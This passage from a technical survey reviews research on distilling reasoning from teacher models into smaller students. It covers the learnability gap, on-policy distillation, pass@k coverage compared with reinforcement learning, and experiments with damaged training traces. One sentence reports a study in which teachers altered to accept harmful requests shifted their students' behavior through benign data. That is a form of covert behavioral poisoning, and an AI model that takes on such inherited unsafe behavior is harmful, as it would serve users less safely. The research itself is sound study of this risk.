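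Reinforcement learning can still work on small models, though. DeepSeek later used it to get a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. That model predated o1, so it is unlikely to have learned from other reasoning models' long traces. The main comparison is also uneven, because the distilled student benefits from all the reinforcement learning that went into its 671-billion-parameter teacher. It shows which method is more efficient for someone who already has a good teacher.

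Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found that a surprisingly small number of traces was enough. They had R1 write one trace for each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on all of them, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. The student scored 61.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.8% for the base model and 50.6% for the best of three models trained from it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems. The student's lead over the best reinforcement-learning model was larger on the 2025 AIME, and it also did better when each model had eight attempts per problem, a comparison that helps test whether teaching adds ability. Although the student had trained only on competition mathematics, it scored 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, up from the base model's 34.9%. Some of that rise may come from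 answering in the proper form, but it is better evidence of generalization than any result from the first students.

Hu and colleagues attribute the student's success to what they call flexible reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning worked through numbered steps, much like the base model, while the student tried an approach, expressed doubt about it and tried another, as R1 does. Like R1, the student often used words such as "wait," "maybe" and "alternatively," which were nearly absent from the other models' traces.

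That looks like the stylistic imitation that Gudibande and colleagues had warned about, so Hu and colleagues blocked the student from writing the words. Its scores dropped but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to express a doubt or a change of plan. The student had therefore learned more than a verbal tic. Whether the changes of plan caused the higher scores is harder to say, because the student's AIME traces were also nearly twice as long as those of the best model trained by reinforcement learning. Length can't be the whole story, since another of those models wrote longer traces than the best one and scored lower. (A Berkeley experiment with 17,000 examples, which comes up later, damaged long traces to find out which parts matter.)

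### When a strong teacher is a poor one

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, asked whether every student benefits from the best teacher. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. Their measure is the difference between two versions of the same student:

$$\Delta_{\text{Large}} = P_{\text{Large}} - P_{\text{Small}}$$

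$P_{\text{Large}}$ is the student's score after learning from a teacher with 72 billion parameters, and $P_{\text{Small}}$ is its score after learning from one with 3 billion. If $P_{\text{Large}} - P_{\text{Small}}$ is negative, the student scored higher with the small teacher. A second difference, calculated the same way, compares learning from a reasoning model's long traces with learning from the short traces of an ordinary model of equal size.

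| Student | Large teacher minus small teacher | Long traces minus short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | +6.5 | +13.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +0.5 | +3.7 |
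| Llama, 70 billion | +4.3 | +3.8 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, and only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the learnability gap. They suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge to learn from a strong teacher, because the gap shrank when they used a 1.5-billion-parameter student already specialized in mathematics. They also found that training on long traces mostly changed how likely the students were to write stylistic words like "wait" and "But."

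DeepSeek's smallest student seems to contradict Li, Yue and colleagues, since it learned a lot from long traces with only 1.5 billion parameters. But it started from a mathematics model and had about a hundred times as many examples. The testing method may matter too. Li, Yue and colleagues had their students always write the most probable token, which DeepSeek found makes models that write long traces repeat themselves more. This would put the students trained on long traces at a disadvantage.

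Kajitsuka and colleagues, who had found that most of these students scored higher before any distillation, raise further objections in their April 2026 re-examination. The original experiment used only the questions that both teachers solved. This makes the comparison cleaner but takes away a strong teacher's main advantage, supplying correct solutions to more and harder questions. Several students were also larger than the 3-billion-parameter teacher, which makes little sense if the aim is a cheap model. The second objection doesn't apply to the small students, where the gap appeared. Li, Yue and colleagues had recommended mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of one proposed remedy for the gap to training settings that happened to change the student less.

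Kajitsuka and colleagues ran their own test on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points, using every problem each teacher solved. When they compared large and small teachers, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, as the gap predicts. When they compared long and short traces, the pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. This nearly reverses the earlier results, in which trace length had the clearer effect. The new results come mostly from single runs on small test sets, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, they found no stable gap.

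They advise checking that distillation helps, and then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ a lot. Most of the stronger teacher's benefit disappeared when they restored the filter, so it had come more from the number of correct traces than from their quality. A small student's failure to learn from a strong teacher is therefore weak evidence about what small models can learn, because the outcome depends so much on the task, the data and the training settings.

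Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, found that a 32-billion-parameter teacher failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of hard problems, which the usual filter would drop from the training data. They instead give the teacher a hint at the point where its uncertainty jumps, so that it can finish the solution. Because a teacher with access to the answer may state it without deriving it, they also remove traces that leap to the conclusion. They report that students trained this way perform better than those trained with ordinary filtering.

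### What students inherit

Two teacher models can give equally correct answers and still produce different students. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, using specialists in fields such as chemistry and physics. They trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers without reasoning steps, using several fine-tuning methods. Some methods preserved more of the model's general ability than others. Each specialist then wrote reasoning traces. The researchers kept the traces that ended in correct answers and trained new students on equal amounts from each specialist.

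The students closely resembled their specialists, with a rank correlation of 0.957 across nine pairs and 27 evaluations, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The pattern held when the student belonged to a different model family, so it doesn't require the two models to share parameters. Nine pairs is a small sample, but an intervention gave a consistent result. When Tu and colleagues penalized a specialist for drifting from the original model, the specialist and its student both moved along the trade-off between specialized and general ability.

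If students inherit their teachers' level of performance in other subjects from correct solutions to chemistry problems, the traces must contain more than a style and an answer, because no trace includes a description of that performance. This holds even if, as a skeptic can say, the students imitate so thoroughly that they copy their teachers' limits. *Imprinting* (2026) looks for a similar effect on behavior. It trains students on correct science and mathematics answers from teachers altered to accept or avoid harmful requests. The data contain no such requests or refusals, but the paper reports that distillation can shift a student's behavior.

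But resembling the teacher doesn't guarantee success. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on the work of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Though the student used every type of action its teacher used, its successful runs shared only 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use. Its failed runs shared 19.3%, a difference too small to explain why some runs succeeded.

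### Correcting the student's own attempts

When a student trained only on finished traces makes a mistake its teacher would never make, it reaches a situation its training data don't cover, and another mistake becomes more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts but scores only the final result, whereas on-policy distillation has the teacher grade each step of those attempts.

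The student first writes an attempt. The teacher then reads it and calculates, for every token, the probability that it would have written the same token at that point. In the most common version, the loss for the token $y_t$ is

$$\ell_t = \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the loss is about 3.9, and if they agree, it is zero. The notation resembles that of ordinary distillation, but $y_{<t}$ is now the student's own text, including its mistakes.

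Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem, without accounting for the ice melting. Scoring the student's tokens by the teacher's probabilities penalized the ones that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written. The method therefore measures where the student departs from what the teacher would have done, not whether the answer is correct.

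On-policy distillation can also take much less computation than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a small model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

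The teacher's corrections seem to help most where the student is failing. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the teacher's guidance with the change that would most improve the student's chance of a right answer. The guidance was reliable on failed attempts and noisy on attempts that were going well. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combined a teacher's preferences with rewards for right answers. The share of problems on which every attempt failed fell quickly and stayed lower than with either method alone, even though the student had learned from successful attempts.

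All this weakens the charge of passive copying, because the student has no model solution to reproduce and has to continue from its own errors. But it is still trained to match the teacher's habits, and Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed how strongly these affect it in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, and used its earlier, weaker version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter R1 student, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the improved model.

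A teacher's score is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. Li, Zuo and colleagues got good results when the teacher worked in a similar way to the student and had also learned something the student hadn't, for instance through further reinforcement learning. A larger teacher trained with the same recipe added little. They also found that the teacher's token-by-token guidance becomes less reliable deep into a long trace, where much of a reasoning model's reasoning takes place.

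The leading companies hide their models' raw traces, so outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the strongest teachers. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) avoids the need for the teacher's token probabilities by having a copy of the student read the teacher's trace and grade the student's attempts, but the method still requires the trace.

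## Whether teaching adds ability or draws out what was there

A student model that scores higher after distillation may have learned to solve new problems or just become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. A score based on one attempt per problem can't distinguish these cases. Researchers let a model try each problem many times, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, this count should hardly rise.

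### Accuracy and pass@k

Suppose a test has $N$ problems and a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ in one attempt. Accuracy is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The chance of failing $k$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p_i)^k$. The expected share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is therefore

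$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model solves the two problems on a test with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Its accuracy is 26%, but its pass@256 is about 99.7%, because it almost always solves even the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0, accuracy rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

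Nobody knows the true $p_i$, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. Pass@k at a large $k$ is often called coverage.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, on a held-out set of olympiad-level problems.

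| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the original 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve. It is less clear from their results whether training reduces coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the olympiad problems, coverage with 256 attempts per problem (pass@256) ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly above the base model.

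The distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 student, by contrast, stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that it learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. They show this only as a graph, but Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 was 70.0%, or 21 of 30 problems, compared with 56.7%, or 17 problems, for its base model. The base model solved no more problems with 512 attempts.

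Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why reinforcement learning and distillation might differ. In reinforcement learning, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share, so the model can lose the rare correct solution before training has reinforced it. Zhou predicts that distillation can avoid this by bringing in solutions from outside, but leaves testing the prediction to future work.

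### How firm the crossing is

The argument that reinforcement learning adds nothing relies heavily on graphs in which two curves cross. The gaps at the right-hand end are often only a few problems wide. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, but three of the crossings could have been chance. The fourth was narrowly significant, but not after correcting for the number of models tested. Tests of this size can easily miss a small loss, so the question remains open for those models.

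The limit on response length also matters, because base models tend to ramble and a response that is cut off counts as wrong. Yang compared a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the original student's responses were cut off, compared with 12% of the further-trained version's, and the curves didn't cross. When the limit was 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed on the same problems.

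On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, Yang found firm crossings for two models of this size and none for two larger, 7-billion-parameter models. One of the models that crossed was ProRL, by Liu and colleagues. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. ProRL gained 11.4 points on the first attempt but was 2.1 points behind at 128 attempts.

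A small group of problems accounts for the whole loss. ProRL never solved 33 problems that the original student had solved at least once, and it solved only about a dozen that the student had not. On most of the lost problems, more than half of its responses gave the same wrong answer. The effect was uneven even between two AIME problems that the original student had each solved 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help with most hard problems while making the model fail completely on a few, which is less harmful than the crossing curves suggest.

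In a controlled comparison, Yang also trained copies of one small base model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. Four copies trained by reinforcement learning improved far more on the first attempt than a copy fine-tuned on 1,405 worked solutions. But they fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, although this reversal was statistically clear for only one of them. The fine-tuned copy never fell behind and solved 24 more problems than the base model, so learning from written solutions did increase the share of problems the model could solve here, by less than one percentage point.

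### Reasoning patterns or new knowledge

If distillation widens coverage, the next question is what the teacher supplied. Kim and colleagues began with a simpler case, in which the teacher was the student model itself after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on up to eight correct answers per training question. Training on its own answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training on answers from the reinforcement-trained version raised it to 74.2%, almost matching that version's 74.8%.

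So reinforcement learning had done more than make the model repeat its old correct answers. Kim and colleagues go further and say that the better answers were absent from the base model's output before training. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the base model may have written similar answers occasionally, mixed in with many worse ones. What it does show is that a student can gain nearly 12 points from a teacher with no wider coverage than its own. (In their tests, the two versions had a pass@256 of 97.2% and 97.0%.)

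Kim and colleagues then tried to separate a teacher's reasoning patterns from its knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each of 7,500 training questions from the base model and dropped every question it never got right. A much stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions to the remaining questions, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per question. They reasoned that the teacher could pass on its reasoning patterns but no new knowledge, because the base model had already solved every question at least once. This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. With more attempts, though, the base model overtook the student, as it also overtakes a model trained with reinforcement learning. The R1 student of the same size stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens coverage only when it brings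 in new knowledge.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two students differed in much more than knowledge. The R1 student learned from about 800,000 examples and the restricted student from 30,000 at most. They had different teachers, and the restricted student saw only questions the base model could answer. Any of these differences could explain the gap. No one measured knowledge directly, either. One right answer in 256 attempts may be a guess, and even a well-reasoned one doesn't guarantee that the base model knows every theorem the teacher uses on that question.

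Kim and colleagues also report that the restricted student failed to solve some of the hardest problems the base model had solved. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the restricted student never solved seven, and the R1 student never solved two. Some of this is luck, because an unchanged model with a one-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 new attempts 37% of the time.

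### Evidence for habits over facts

Hu and colleagues credit flexible reasoning instead, and their 920 traces seem too few to teach much mathematics. Yet with eight attempts per problem, their student model solved 74.7% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 27.9% for its base model and 53.4% for the best model trained by reinforcement learning. On the February 2025 HMMT, another competition, the figures were 65.0%, 10.0% and 38.3%.

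To measure flexible reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o count the places where a response changed approach or questioned its own progress. The student's responses on the 2024 AIME averaged nearly eight of each. When the researchers blocked words such as "wait," both averages fell to about four and a half, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3%. In one published response, the student switched to Chinese for the expressions of doubt that were blocked in English.

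This fits their account, but it conflicts with one of Kim and colleagues' findings. Their small model learned very well from the reinforcement-trained model's answers, which were no longer than the base model's and contained fewer words like "wait." Something besides visible doubt evidently makes a trace worth learning from. The 920 traces also included problems that the base model may never have solved, so they could have carried new knowledge as well as new habits. Eight attempts are too few to measure coverage, because a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will nearly always fail all eight and appear unable to solve it.

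*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, September 2026) also suggests that habits pass from teacher to student more easily than facts do. It studies a different form of distillation, applied during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict text from a smaller, better collection. The student had 1 billion parameters and had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It learned from the probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter teacher gave to every possible next token in the collection, rather than from written traces.

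A student trained with the standard form of this distillation scored 57.8% on GSM8K, compared with 40.4% for one given ordinary training on the same text. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the distilled student scored lower, at 53.9% compared with 56.7%. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's confidence in predicting the next token, which was usually high in mathematics and much lower in ordinary web text. By that stage the student had already learned most of the facts that the teacher predicted confidently, and the facts it still lacked were mostly ones for which the teacher's predictions were uncertain. Where those predictions were most uncertain, distillation reinforced the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

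If "new knowledge" means quiz-style facts, this makes it harder to believe that distillation works mainly by supplying them. But a technique for solving equations is also knowledge, and it may respond to distillation more as GSM8K scores do than as TriviaQA scores do. He and colleagues also found that the same distillation improved both reasoning and recall in a student trained from scratch, so the balance between the two gains depends on what the student already knows. They did not measure coverage.

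### Combining a teacher with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can apparently widen the range of problems a model can solve if the model first gets help with those it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled a model 256 times per problem to find the edge of what it could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's traces for about 20 problems near that edge, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models, compared with half a point below after ordinary reinforcement learning. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

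Every round starts with a teacher's traces, so this is evidence for a mixture of distillation and reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores look much too low. One of the five models was an 8-billion-parameter student of the updated R1, apparently the one that scored 86% on the 2024 AIME in the results Thinking Machines Lab cites. Here it scored 0.0% on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. Something in the test must have held it back, perhaps a limit on length, and part of the reported gain may come from the models learning to cope with the test conditions. The method makes sense given what is known about groups of failed attempts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

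### What a rare success shows

So far, a problem has counted as within a model's ability if the model solves it once in a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this standard fails if attempts are unlimited, since random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. On some tests, guessing can still affect the results with that many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem 64% of the time.

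The researchers checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base models' successes. They removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes guess without writing any steps, and the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. They also read the traces behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved seven of these problems in under 5% of its attempts, and for five of the seven it had written at least one sound solution. On GSM8K it had done so for 24 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' coverage, though it probably explains some of it on the AIME.

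One of the base-model solutions they print as correct shows how hard it is to tell whether a model already had an ability. The problem gives the numbers of townspeople who own various items and asks how many own all four. The model uses a correct formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805, also 100 too low. The formula subtracts the second sum from the first, so the errors happen to cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73.

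A base model also can't pick out the correct answer from its own attempts. Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 97.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, but its most common answer was right on only 72.0%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved practically the same share at least once, and its most common answer was right on 80.8%. On about a quarter of the problems, then, the base model produced the correct answer at least once, but someone would have to know the answer already to find it among the attempts.

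It is equally unsafe to conclude that a model can't solve a problem because none of its sampled answers were correct. Kim and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about 1%. When a student model solves a problem that its base model never solved, training may have raised its chance of success from one in a thousand, a rate that no practical number of attempts would distinguish from zero.

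Coverage also understates gains in reliability. If a solution has ten steps and a model chooses correctly at each step 60% of the time, it will get through all ten in 0.6% of attempts, which gives it a pass@256 of 79%. If training raises the rate at each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 60% of the time. Most of that ability was there from the start if measured by coverage, but before training the model would have been useless on this problem to anyone who couldn't check its answers.

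## What students learn from damaged explanations

Repeated sampling can show how much a student gained from its teacher's traces, but not which part of the traces produced the gain. To find out, researchers can damage part of the traces and train again. If a student learns by following its teacher's reasoning, it should learn less when that reasoning is damaged. Ho and colleagues' student had already coped with accidental faults in over a quarter of its training traces. Later researchers deliberately shuffled words, randomized numbers and attached wrong explanations to right answers, and often the students' performance hardly fell.

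If damaging the traces lowers the student's score, the student was probably using whatever the researchers damaged. If the score holds up, the student may have been ignoring the trace, enough of the trace may have survived, or the task may never have required any steps. Researchers can check the last possibility by training a student on answers alone. If it does as well as a student trained on good traces, the traces gave no benefit that damage could remove.

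### Explanations after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) first compared students trained to write the trace and then the answer, which is the usual order, with students trained to write the answer first. They used three small student models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher's trace includes the reason that bodybuilders are usually stronger.

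The table gives GPT-2's scores in percent.

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Trace, then answer | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Answer, then trace | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled trace, then answer | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled trace | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

All three students did better on all three tasks when the answer came first. A student that answers first can't use a trace it hasn't written yet. Someone could stop it right after the answer and the score would be the same. The benefit must therefore come from training, and the loss shows how that can happen. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and a trace $r$, it splits into two terms:

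$$-\log P_\theta(a,r \mid x) = -\log P_\theta(a \mid x) - \log P_\theta(r \mid x,a)$$

Only $P_\theta(a \mid x)$ matters at test time, but both terms adjust the same parameters. To reduce the second term, the student has to predict words like "strength" and "throw" after a question about pitching, and learning that connection can also help it pick the answer. Wei and colleagues found that steps after the answer didn't help in a prompt. The two findings are compatible because a prompt doesn't change the parameters.

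The order of the words hardly mattered when the trace came after the answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues cut the traces from an average of 36 tokens to the 15 that most influenced an earlier student's answers, GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA, and 71.2% when they also shuffled those 15 tokens. But the choice of words did matter, because the useful ones connected the question to its answer. When they replaced each trace with the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, the score was 63.8%, about the same as with no trace.

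Training students on shuffled traces placed before the answer sharply lowered their accuracy. At test time, the student had to write its own jumbled trace before answering. GPT-2 fell from 67.2% to 34.6% on CommonsenseQA, far below the student trained on answers alone. Part of the drop was probably because students often gave no valid answer. QuaRel offers only two choices, so guessing would give about 50%, yet GPT-2 scored 32.9% and Gemma-2B 20.5%. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar breakdown when they replaced many of the words in the traces with a mask symbol. Students trained on masked traces before the answer wrote long rows of masks, often until they reached the length limit.

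Another experiment put meaningless filler tokens before the answer to test whether a trace helps only by giving the student more computation. GPT-2 improved as tokens were added, up to about 11, then leveled off and eventually got worse. It never matched the student trained on real traces.

The study is convincing evidence that training on explanations can improve a student that does no written reasoning at test time. It is much weaker evidence about multi-step problems, because commonsense questions rarely need several steps. The teacher had also seen the right answer before explaining it, and its trace for the baseball question starts with "The answer is B because." A student that learns from such a trace gives its answer by the fourth word, even in the version where the trace is supposed to come before the answer. Answering first should be a real handicap in long addition.

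### Damaging long traces in mathematics

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long mathematics and programming traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 5 of 30 problems (16.7%) to 17 (56.7%). Training fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well. Earlier research had found such training poor at adding knowledge, so they suggest that the student mostly learned patterns of reasoning. On olympiad problems, the trained student also did about as well as the original model did with 2 to 16 attempts and a checker to pick the best one. This is some evidence that the original model could already produce the solutions.

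For the damage tests, the researchers used a smaller set of 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They altered the traces in various ways and trained a new student on each version. The table shows percentage scores on the 2024 AIME and averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
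| Correct and undamaged | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomized | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling all the steps leaves about two points of the 12-point gain from training. This is measured from the untrained student's average of 54.2%, which is the mean of the four scores in Li, Cao and colleagues' table and the figure they use elsewhere in the paper. The table prints the average as 56.7%, which would mean that shuffling removes the entire gain.

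Many of the smaller score differences mean little because two of the four tests are short. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the AMC has only 40 problems. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the student's average score by 3.2 points, but three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points. The score from undamaged traces is also uncertain, because a student trained on 17,000 correct QwQ traces solved two fewer AIME problems than the one trained on 4,618. The harm from shuffling is better established because scores also fell on the two larger tests, from 89.2% to 81.8% on MATH-500 and from 58.5% to 49.1% on OlympiadBench.

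Students trained on shuffled steps still looked like reasoning models. On the AIME, they wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, compared with 13,000 for the student trained on intact traces, and they used words like "wait" and "alternatively" more often. Over 92% of their responses opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. So a long response full of second thoughts isn't enough to solve the problems. This helps with a question that Hu and colleagues' work had left open, because it suggests that visible changes of plan are useful only when they respond to something earlier in the trace.

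Correct written solutions did not make up for missing reasoning steps. Each training example had a long passage of thinking followed by a tidy written solution, and Li, Cao and colleagues moved or deleted steps only in the thinking. The student whose examples had all these steps deleted was still trained on thousands of correct, fully explained solutions, but it performed worse than before training.

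### Why "structure, not content" is too strong

*Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* rightly dropped its preprint's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" When the researchers randomized every digit in the explanations but kept the steps in order, the student got by far the worst score in the table.

The surprising result is how well the student did with 70% of the digits randomized, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the researchers replace a share $q$ of the digits, each with a random digit from 0 to 9. The chance that a given digit is still right, and the chance that it has become one particular wrong digit, are

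$$P(\text{right}) = (1-q) + \frac{q}{10}, \qquad P(\text{a given wrong digit}) = \frac{q}{10}$$

With $q = 0.7$, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies will still assign the right digit the highest probability. With $q = 1$, every digit appears 10% of the time, so the student can't learn which one is right. The real case is messier because the student's predictions also depend on the earlier damaged digits. On this account, the student could recover the right numbers from noisy data, which doesn't mean that it can do without them.

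Another possible explanation for the collapse at 100% is that the researchers apparently randomized the digits of the final answers along with the rest. The student would then have learned to end with a random number and would fail nearly every problem, however well it reasoned. A fairer test would randomize the digits in the steps and leave the answers intact. The result contradicts the slogan as worded, but it doesn't show how much the intermediate numbers matter.

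### How wrong a wrong trace is

In a much larger test, students have since learned almost as much from traces with wrong final answers as from traces with correct ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained separate students on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several students and five mathematics tests, those trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain over the untrained models. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups usually scored within about a point of each other.

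The students trained on wrong solutions hadn't simply memorized the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues tested them on the problems they had trained on. One 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1% of these problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions. The student trained on correct solutions solved 36.4%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a student to organize what it already knows into structured steps. They trained two larger students only on problems that each could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students improved about as much as those trained on a random selection of 3,000 problems. This fits the evidence that habits pass from teacher to student more easily than facts do. But Yu and colleagues measured average accuracy, so the students could have become more reliable, as Kim and colleagues' restricted student did,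 without becoming able to solve a wider range of problems.

They also mixed correct and wrong traces. A small student trained on only 512 correct traces averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests, and adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised the average to 26.4%. Part of the gain may come from having six times as much text to train on. Adding wrong traces helped less when correct ones were plentiful.

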